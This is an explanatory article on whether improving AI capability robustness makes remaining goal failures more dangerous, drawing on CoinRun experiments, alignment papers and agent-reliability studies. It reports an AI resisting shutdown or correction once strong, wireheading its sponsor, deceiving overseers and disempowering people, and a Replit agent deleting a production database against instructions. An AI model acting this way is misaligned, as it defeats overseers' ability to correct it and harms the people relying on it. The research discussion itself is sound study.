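# Whether improving capability robustness makes residual goal failures more dangerous

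## Two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation

Capability robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system's skills hold up in situations that differ systematically from its training. Goal robustness is how well the system keeps pursuing its designers' intended goal in those situations. A system can keep its skills but lose the intended goal, and competently pursue one that nobody intended. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree on whether improving capability robustness makes the remaining goal failures more dangerous.

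### Training, deployment and distribution shift

Most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that developers write by hand. During training, the system works through a huge number of examples or practice situations, a scoring rule grades the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, the system is an agent that acts step by step in an environment, such as a game or a simulated factory, and the score is a number called the reward. Deployment is when people put the trained system to use.

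The training distribution is the set of situations in training, together with how often each one comes up. Distribution shift occurs when the system later meets situations that differ systematically from these, and the system is then out of distribution. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. People do this easily, but the classifier's accuracy falls. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes similar trouble for agents. A robot trained in simulation meets slightly different physics in the real world. A factory controller trained on runs of fixed length is used in a plant where the run never ends and its observations slowly drift. Some shift is hard to avoid because developers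 often cannot collect training data that match the conditions of use.

In everyday language, a system that holds up under such changes is reliable. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions such as distribution shift. A system can fall short of that standard by doing its intended job badly or by doing a different job well. A score for the intended job alone does not show which happened.

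### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that researchers use to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past lava and moving monsters. According to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a level ends if the agent touches an obstacle or after 1,000 steps, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

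Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these standard levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and skilfully reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, and often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the end required the same actions, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Getting to the end was a proxy goal, which is a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin under these conditions. They reply that this is what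 makes the problem hard, because complex, realistic environments are likely to contain many such proxies.

Even "get to the end" only loosely described what the agent had learned. In a later experiment, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 runs where this agent got that far, it kept moving right and passed through the wall, which fits "move right" better than "reach the wall".

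An agent can also fail at CoinRun by dying or getting stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent whose view of the game is corrupted by a change in contrast. Such an agent may drop into a lava pit that it would have cleared in training. This is a capability failure, in which the system acts incompetently in the new situation. The agent that dodges every obstacle but leaves the coin behind shows a goal failure, in which the system acts competently towards a goal nobody intended.

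The two examples also involve different sorts of shift. A change of contrast makes the game harder to read, but it does nothing to separate the coin from the end of the level. Moving the coin does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contains a formal definition of a shift that separates a proxy from the true goal. Call a level "distinguishing" if the true goal and the proxy call for substantially different behaviour on it. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The shift is proxy-distinguishing when

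0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1,

and the case of most concern has α very close to zero and β very close to one. Training then supplies almost no evidence against the proxy, while in deployment the difference matters nearly every time. In the CoinRun experiment α was zero, because the coin never left the end of the level, and β was high, because a randomly placed coin seldom lands there.

### When a failure counts as a goal failure

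Running past a coin does not by itself prove a goal failure. Suppose the coin lay on a ledge too high for the agent to reach. An agent that was trying to get it might also end up at the right-hand wall without it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, deal with such cases by building a condition about ability into their definition. On their account goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting,

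- the system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Under the condition about ability, missing the coin on the high ledge is a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached it whatever its goal was. In the actual experiment, the agent could have reached the coin with the same running and jumping it used to get to the end, so lack of skill does not explain the result. The requirement that the behaviour fit some other goal excludes cases in which the system breaks or acts at random.

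It is hard to tell whether a system has an ability that it does not use. Shah, Varma and colleagues offer a provisional test, which counts a system as capable of a task in a given setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning may mean a little further training or, for a language model, a better-worded prompt. By this test, an agent that needs only brief retraining to start collecting displaced coins was already capable of collecting them, whereas an agent that needs long practice at jumping lacked the ability to jump well.

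The word "goal" has a weak meaning here. Koch and colleagues ascribe a "behavioral objective" to a system whenever describing the system as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does. They do not assume that the agent represents the objective internally. They exclude the empty description on which an agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, since that would give every system a goal, including one that acts at random.

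Goal misgeneralization covers only goal failures that arise even though the training reward was correct. An agent may also pursue an unintended goal because the reward itself was faulty, which is called reward misspecification. Koch and colleagues point out that the agent's score can distinguish the two. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

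Koch and colleagues also observed goal misgeneralization in a maze where an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. The proxy it pursued, collecting keys, had been a means to the intended goal of opening chests.

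*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert agent visited the spheres in that order, and following it earned reward. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward.

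The other case is a language model, Gopher, and involves no reward. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, where the model first had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns. It then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given an expression with none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?". The error is harmless, but it has the same structure as the one in CoinRun. Every correct answer in the examples had come after at least one question, and the model kept asking questions even when it had no unknown values to ask for.

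### How the vocabulary arose

In 2018, before the experiments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a novel situation, from "malign" ones, in which it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, represented this distinction with two axes, which he called "something like" capabilities and alignment. He observed that people had usually treated robustness as a single quantity because they could measure it by comparing a system's performance in training with its performance elsewhere. He acknowledged that his two axes had no obvious measure yet and offered them as an intuitive framing.

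Mikulik's note grew out of work with Evan Hubinger and others on learned optimization, the possibility that a trained system itself searches for actions that serve some internal objective. He wrote specifically about such systems, but later authors dropped the restriction. A month after *2-D Robustness* appeared, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, described the idea as dividing robustness into "capability robustness" and "alignment robustness". *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) then gave definitions that apply to any agent whose behaviour suggests an objective. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on that objective out of distribution, whatever the objective is. It is "objective robust" if pursuing that objective perfectly would cause no serious harm, as judged by the objective used in training.

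Koch and colleagues used the term "objective robustness" in their 2021 paper, which contained the first explicit demonstrations of such failures in trained agents. When they revised the paper for a conference in 2022, they changed the term to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed. They wanted to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and avoid having two names for one phenomenon. The newer name and the distinction behind it are both still in use. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the distinction for agents that set their own targets, contrasting how competently an agent carries out a target with whether the target is valid.

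### The four cases

For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues also tried to measure the difference. They took a grid of 20 by 20 squares and generated paths to imitate different kinds of agent. One path led straight to the goal square wherever it was. Another led straight to the square where the goal used to be. A third wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. For each path, they compared the explanation that it came from an agent heading for some square on the grid with the explanation that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns the current observation into a move. The probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for both direct paths and 0.07 for the wandering one. The method thus grouped the goal failure with success rather than with the breakdown in capability. However, the researchers had designed these paths to be clear cases, and they warn that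 the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Mikulik's two axes give four combinations, but the grid had no example of an agent that loses both its skills and its goal. CoinRun can illustrate all four, including this one, with a level where the coin is not at the end.

| | The intended goal holds up | A proxy goal takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Skills hold up | The agent avoids the obstacles and collects the coin wherever it lies. This is success. | The agent avoids the obstacles, passes the coin by and runs to the end of the level. This is a goal failure. |
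| Skills break down | The agent heads for the coin but falls into lava or gets stuck. This is a capability failure. | The agent heads for the end of the level but falls into lava or gets stuck. This is a capability failure too, and the wrong goal has little chance to show. |

Improving capability robustness alone moves an agent from the lower row to the upper row of the same column. An agent that was heading for the coin now collects it, and one that was heading for the end of the level now gets there.

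## The case that capability robustness alone can increase danger

Some alignment researchers expect a powerful system in the real world to do limited damage if it breaks down and far more if it competently pursues the wrong goal, so improving its skills without improving its goals would make matters worse. In CoinRun, the two failures are equally bad. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level earns nothing, and so does one that falls into lava, so nobody is worse off if better skills only replace the second failure with the first.

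### Preferring confusion to misdirected competence

Mikulik described robustness along two axes, capability and alignment, and argued that robust capabilities are good only insofar as robust alignment matches them. If robustness were a single quantity, more of it would always be better. He added that people may prefer some systems to be "totally confused" in a new situation rather than competent at pursuing the wrong objective.

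His example is a system with a wrong goal that people try to switch off. A sufficiently capable system might hinder them, but only if its skills extend to shutdown attempts, which its training may never have included. If its skills fail there, the system is easy to stop. Its lack of capability robustness is then an accidental safeguard, which better generalization would remove.

Koch and colleagues make the same point by comparing the damage each failure can do. They argue that an incompetent system can at worst cause an accident, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, while a system with a wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly by the standard of the true reward and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. They also list robust skills as a precondition for goal failure. An agent that trains on too narrow a range of situations tends to memorise sequences of actions that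 stop working when anything changes, so it cannot competently pursue any goal in a new setting, including a wrong one. However, they assert the limit on damage from incompetence without testing it, because the agents in their experiments played games in which nothing serious could go wrong.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had already described a similar reversal: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Bostrom imagines that driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents over the years as they become smarter. People infer that smarter AI is safer, which is true of those machines because their accidents come from errors of judgment. Developers then apply the same lesson to a far more general AI and release it after it behaves well in tests, which leads to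 disaster.

In one version of this story, the AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction. In another, the early good behaviour involves no deceit. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by doing good work. As it grows more capable, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The developers specified the wrong goal, so this is not goal misgeneralization. But greater skill still has the effect that Mikulik describes, because it gives the AI more ways to pursue the same goal.

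The general concern now appears in mainstream assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, says that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively and deceive users and developers systematically.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, contrast harms from misdirected competence with harms from incompetence. Their example is research on reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up false statements. Someone worried about misinformation has reason to welcome this research, but someone worried about AI systems taking control from people may object to it, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes models more competent. Jha and colleagues describe this objection without endorsing it, and they leave open how often measures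 against hallucination increase the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers.

### Why breakdowns seem less dangerous

A system that behaves well on average may still fail catastrophically on a rare input. Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures because he wanted to know which of these failures researchers could hope to rule out completely. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, and proposed concentrating on malign ones.

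Christiano's reason is that the harm from a malign failure consistently favours whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, at the expense of what people value. In a benign failure, the system may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker who has found a weakness. He compares the effect to that of a physical or computer-security vulnerability, which can be very destructive but does not systematically disfavour human values. The difference matters most when many systems fail, because errors that serve one goal add up in a way that scattered errors do not.

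He thought benign failures may still pose an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) in high-stakes situations, just as human incompetence may. In his view, a malign failure poses such a risk even without any other dangerous technology or situation.

Christiano also considered malign failures less likely and perhaps easier to prevent. A malign failure requires intelligent behaviour, and training makes a part of the system intelligent only if that part does something during training. The failure must therefore reuse machinery that was active in training, under conditions that make it behave badly. Researchers who could read a system's internal workings would know where to look. A benign failure gives them no such clue, because it can come from a part of the system that training hardly affected.

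Christiano admitted that the line between the two is not always crisp. If a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction, even a slight error directs its full intelligence towards something the person doesn't want, though the error at first looks like a benign gap in knowledge. In a design like this, incompetence does systematically disfavour human values. Christiano hoped that researchers could draw a sharper line by aiming for corrigible systems, which remain open to human correction, instead of systems that try to bring about the best outcome, but he called this hope highly speculative.

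His exception also limits the case against improving competence. When a system of this kind gets better at predicting preferences, that gain in skill also improves its goal.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "mistakes" from "misalignment". In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include biases the system could not put into words.

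Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, because defences against deliberate attackers should also stop most accidents and ordinary safety engineering already keeps severe harm from human error very rare. They add that making systems more capable is a large part of reducing mistakes. They think a mistake could most plausibly be disastrous in scientific research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger, or in military use, where competition may lead people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. These are expert judgments based on experience with human accidents, and nobody has measured the relative harms for advanced AI.

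### How a better planner can do worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a mechanism by which better skills could increase goal failures. They consider an agent that chooses its actions by planning, with the help of two models that it has learned from training:

- A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each possible state of the world sₜ, given the previous state and the agent's last action. It holds what the agent has learned about how the world works.
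- A reward model predicts how much reward each state brings. It holds what the agent has learned about which outcomes are worth reaching.

At each step, PlaNet, an agent from 2018, estimates the current state of the world from its observations and past actions. It then generates many possible sequences of actions, uses its transition model to predict where each would lead, and uses its reward model to estimate the total reward for each. It repeats this process to refine its plan.

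The two models can fail separately. For example, a planner of this kind in CoinRun could have a reward model that assigns a high value to the wall at the end of the level and none to the coin. If the agent then enters a level where the coin has moved and jumps are slightly shorter, its transition model, which learned the old physics, could wrongly predict that a certain jump will clear the lava. The agent would jump and die before its wrong goal could matter.

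If researchers then improved only the transition model, so that it predicted jumps correctly under the new physics, the planner would reject the fatal jump and follow a safe route past the coin to the wall. It would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. This improvement would not correct the reward model, because accurately predicting where a jump will land provides no information about whether landing there is desirable.

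Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that typically improve generalization may be "ineffective or harmful" when goals misgeneralize. Better prediction can also give a planner more options. A planner that can foresee only the results of simple actions will choose among those, while one with an accurate picture of the world can find elaborate plans that the faulty reward model rates highly, like the electrodes in Bostrom's example. Establishing how much worse the outcomes become takes theorems and experiments.

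This is a thought experiment that assumes separate reward and transition models. Ngo and colleagues did not build a planner with a biased reward model and then improve its transition model, and they note that it is unclear what exactly PlaNet learned to represent. Many modern systems, including most language models, are single networks with no separate world model for engineers to upgrade. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a single network could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly. Similar reasoning would then apply, but they consider how far existing networks do this an important open question.

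### Why skills might outrun goals

The planner shows how a system's skills could improve while its goal stays wrong. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that this will happen by default once AI systems become general enough to master fields far outside their training.

Soares bases the prediction on a difference between skills and goals. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a logical structure, as arithmetic underlies every problem of counting and sharing. He compares good capabilities to a well that a system slides into from many starting points. The system's goal is a "free parameter", since a good thinker can apply the same methods to almost any end. He sees no comparable force pulling an AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

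He illustrates this with a fictional team that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The team teaches the AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. Both lessons seem to work. When the AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, the lesson against wishful thinking still holds because it is part of thinking well, but the lesson about shutdown fails because being shut down interferes with almost anything the AI might be trying to do.

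Soares goes further than Mikulik, whose argument requires only that skills can improve without goals improving. Soares expects growing capability to break alignment that had seemed sound, so that goals get worse as skills improve. His main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex for their own sake and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. That is a single case, and Soares grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee such problems and adjust training. He also concedes that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he would expect has already appeared.

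### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation, invented here for illustration and not taken from any of these authors, can show when more reliability would do harm. Consider a system in a new situation, and let

- r be the chance that the system stays competent,
- q be the chance that its goal is wrong if it does stay competent,
- b be the benefit when it competently pursues the intended goal,
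- c be the cost when it breaks down, and
- m be the cost when it competently pursues a wrong goal.

The expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

V = r[(1 − q)b − qm] − (1 − r)c.

Raising r replaces some breakdowns with competent behaviour. With probability 1 − q the new behaviour is a success, and the outcome improves by b + c. With probability q it is misdirected, and the outcome worsens by m − c. Raising r therefore lowers the expected value when q(m − c) is greater than (1 − q)(b + c), which simplifies to

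q > (b + c)/(b + m).

If b = c = 1 and m = 100, misdirection is a hundred times as harmful as a breakdown, and the threshold is 2/101, or about 2%. Suppose q is 5% and researchers raise r from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of success rises from 47.5% to 85.5% and the chance of a breakdown falls from 50% to 10%, but V drops from −2.5 to −3.7 because the chance of misdirection rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. Someone who counted only successes would see a large improvement and miss the drop in V.

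The example also shows what Mikulik's requirement that alignment "match" capabilities could mean. q must fall from 5% to about 3.7% for the more reliable system to be as good as the old one. Misdirection is then still more frequent than before, at 3.3%, but the extra successes and avoided breakdowns make up for it. Someone unwilling to accept any increase in misdirection would need q to fall to about 2.8%. If q is already below the 2% threshold, it doesn't need to fall at all. For example, if q stays at 1%, the same rise in r improves V from about −0.5 to −0.1. Mikulik's wording is too strict in this respect, since greater capability robustness can be worth having on its own when wrong goals are rare enough.

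How rare they must be depends on the costs:

| Benefit of success (b) | Cost of a breakdown (c) | Cost of misdirection (m) | Reliability does harm when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% (never) |

In the last row, c = m, so a breakdown is as bad as misdirection. More reliability then never hurts, whatever the value of q.

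One objection to the example with q at 5% is that both versions of the system have a negative expected value, so it would be sensible to use neither. Whenever raising r does harm in this model, the system is worse than one that always breaks down, which is itself worse than leaving the system switched off. People might still use it if they did not know q, as in Bostrom's story, or if the harm from misdirection fell on others.

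But the reply leaves out the situations that the system already handles well. Suppose that 99 situations in 100 are familiar and bring a benefit of 1 each, and the other is new and has the values just given. The system with r = 0.5 is worth 0.965 per situation on average, and the one with r = 0.9 is worth 0.953. Both are worth using, but the one that breaks down more often in new situations is slightly better. A system that broke down in every new situation would be better than either, at 0.98. Mikulik's preference for confusion makes practical sense for systems of this sort.

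### What the argument assumes

The calculation raises r while holding q fixed, and researchers disagree about whether this is realistic. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate that Soares's essay started, presents a case for his claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment and a case for the opposite claim. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems will act and how much people will supervise them. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a developer has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints with a single model, and that a change intended to improve one property has unforeseen effects on others. If so, improving r would seldom leave q unchanged, though q could rise or fall.

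The calculation also uses the same q for every new situation. When a system's skills begin to hold up in stranger situations, the calculation should use the q for those situations. That q may be higher than the system's record suggests, because a proxy that agrees with the intended goal in mildly unfamiliar conditions can diverge from it in very unfamiliar ones.

The threshold is low only if m is also far greater than c, which is not true of every goal failure. When the language model Gopher output the question "What's 6?" before doing a sum, pursuing its unintended goal wasted a few seconds of the user's time, and a breakdown would have been worse. In the military systems and dangerous research that Shah, Irpan and colleagues single out, even a mistake could be catastrophic, so c could approach m. The argument is strongest for systems that could do great damage on purpose but little by accident.

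Finally, q must not be negligible, and the evidence for this is thin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralization, but the proof does not show how often this happens. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, and mixed evidence on whether it would become easier or harder to address. The 2026 edition lists it among the ways misalignment can arise, but illustrates it with the agent that missed the coin.

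Shah, Irpan and colleagues are similarly unsure about the most serious case, in which an AI deliberately disempowers people to achieve a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want. They think this would require faults in the training signal that the AI learns to exploit, goal misgeneralization, and enough capability to plan in new situations. They consider such faults common and the planning ability very likely to arise. They rate the chance that misgeneralization leads to harmful long-term goals anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible", and as of April 2025 they had not observed a case. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Wiblin says most people working on AI safety take the opposite view.

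Even a small q can be too high if m is very large. With m at 1,000, the threshold in the illustration is only 0.2%. To be 95% confident that q is below that, testers would need about 1,500 independent trials in which the system stayed competent and never pursued a wrong goal, compared with about 150 trials for a threshold of 2%. The trials would also have to resemble the new situations the system will meet, which testers may not be able to foresee.

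## The case that reliability is always a gain

In the numerical illustration, more reliability increased the total harm because a wrong goal did a hundred times as much harm as a breakdown. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry seldom face that problem. Their machines hurt people mostly by malfunctioning, so a machine that malfunctions less often is safer. People who extend this experience to AI argue that unreliable systems are already harming people, and that high enough standards of reliability would expose wrong goals as well as breakdowns.

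### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the methods of safety engineering to catastrophic risks from AI. They break down the risk from any single source of danger as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

The hazard is the source of danger, including how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, and reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

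Hendrycks and Mazeika match each factor with a kind of AI research. Alignment research reduces hazards within the system, such as dangerous goals or dishonesty. Monitoring reduces exposure by identifying hazards. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, because a robust system withstands attacks and unusual situations. On this account, robustness is like the protective clothing, which makes a worker safer whichever chemical leaks.

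The case for robustness also covers systems that guard against an AI with a wrong goal. Developers may one day use one AI to score how well another AI's actions fit human values, and use further AIs to monitor for destructive behaviour. If either kind of system fails on strange inputs, a capable agent can exploit the weakness. Making these systems more robust makes it harder for an agent to pursue a wrong goal.

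For the agent itself, the equation supports robustness only if the other factors stay the same. If robustness halves vulnerability, the risk halves as long as the hazard does not change, but the risk rises if the agent has a wrong goal and its more reliable skills more than double the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and say that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, so the equation cannot show which effect is larger.

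### Nines of reliability

Engineers often count reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this measure to existential catastrophe. For simplicity, they assume that such a catastrophe occurs at random at a constant average rate, so one more nine makes the average wait ten times as long. For example, a 1% chance of catastrophe each year means an average wait of about 100 years, and a 0.1% chance means about 1,000 years. They conclude that extra nines keep their value no matter how many a system already has, because humanity cannot recover from even one existential catastrophe.

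In that calculation, a failure is a catastrophe from any cause, including a wrong goal. More reliability in this sense is good by definition, but it doesn't follow that better skills would provide it.

The opposing case's best answer to Mikulik is a similar calculation for ordinary tasks. In the earlier illustration, r was the chance that the system stays competent and q the chance that its goal is wrong if it does. The system does what people intended with probability r(1 − q). Better skills can raise r to 1, but they cannot raise the success rate above 1 − q. If q is 5%, that limit is 95%, or 1.3 nines. Reaching three nines also requires getting q below 0.1%, which means correcting the goal. A strict enough standard of reliability therefore limits both capability failures and goal failures.

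Reliability gains that fall short of that standard can lower a system's expected value. When r rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the illustration, the system went from 0.3 nines to 0.8, but its expected value fell. Two systems with the same number of nines can also differ greatly in the harm they do. For example, two systems might both succeed 90% of the time, but one always breaks down when it fails, while the other pursues a wrong goal in half of its failures. Using the harm the illustration assigns to each kind of failure, the second system does about 50 times as much expected harm.

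A reliability figure such as 99.999% also applies only to the situations in which someone has measured success. An agent could succeed on 99.999% of CoinRun levels with the coin at the far end and still ignore the coin when it is placed anywhere else.

### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made an early version of the argument from actual harm in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They criticize AI's critics, as well as its sellers, for tending to assume that deployed systems work. Debate then turns to misuse, bias or loss of control and skips whether a system does its job at all. For instance, Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud, and one person it accused had to file for bankruptcy.

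Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face;
- engineering failures, such as building a formula on corrupt data;
- failures after deployment, including poor robustness to changed conditions; and
- failures of communication, in which sellers overstate what a product can do.

They call fears of losing control of a superintelligent agent extremely premature. They argue that worrying about giving an AI the wrong objective assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. This objection was stronger for the products they studied, which date from 2012 to 2021, than it is for agents that now write code and manage databases by themselves.

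Raji and colleagues say that deployed AI systems "often" do not work, but they do not claim that such failures cause most of the harm people suffer from AI. They started with a public database of over 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 in which the technology was supposedly AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. Because they selected the cases for failure, the cases cannot show what share of all AI harm failure causes.

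Some of these failures also resemble wrong goals more than missing skills. Developers who cannot measure what they care about often train a system on a substitute they can measure. Predictive policing tools learn from police records because accurate data on where and when crimes occur do not exist, and the records partly reflect where the police chose to look. Making such a tool better at predicting the records would not fix this. Raji and colleagues think a product that does not work should not be on the market, and they do not propose making every broken product more reliable.

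In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the demand for reliability is a defence against wrong goals, because a system will have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before people let it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with a badly wrong goal would thus fail before it could do much harm.

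This reverses Bostrom's story, in which good behaviour in tests persuades people to release a dangerous AI. Which is right depends on whether a wrong goal shows early. The paperclip robot's wrong goal shows early because theft is visible even on a small errand, while the CoinRun agent's stays hidden until someone moves the coin. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns, about functionality in general, that some problems appear only in real use, so even informative tests may not be enough.

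Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a system's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and building defences outside the system. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that people do not yet know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further research.

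### Measuring the reliability of agents

Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to measure how reliable AI agents are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

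- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result in the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, formats change or users phrase a request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm results when it does.

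Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Progress was clearest in safety, where recent models broke far fewer rules.

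Such lapses can be damaging. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%) before unreliability stops being a concern. They expect each further nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before.

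Their measure of consistency shows how a goal failure can look reliable. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. A CoinRun agent that missed the coin on every run would therefore score 1. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate consistency from accuracy, and they argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to correct than one that fails at random.

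Reliability also makes a wrong goal easier to notice, because the agent pursues it the same way each time. If an agent runs past the coin it was meant to collect in every test, testers can easily see the pattern, but if it falls into lava in half of the tests, they may blame clumsiness for the missed coins. This helps only if someone thinks to move the coin before the agent is in use.

Predictability and safety could help as well. If an agent accurately reported that it was unlikely to do what the user wanted, people would have a reason to step in. Limits on the damage an agent can do would reduce m, the harm from misdirection. Neither gain in reliability requires the agent to have the right goal, although the first requires honest reports.

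The safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains the figures for one model. GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 93.6% of cases, and the average severity of its violations was 0.6, so its score was

1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96.

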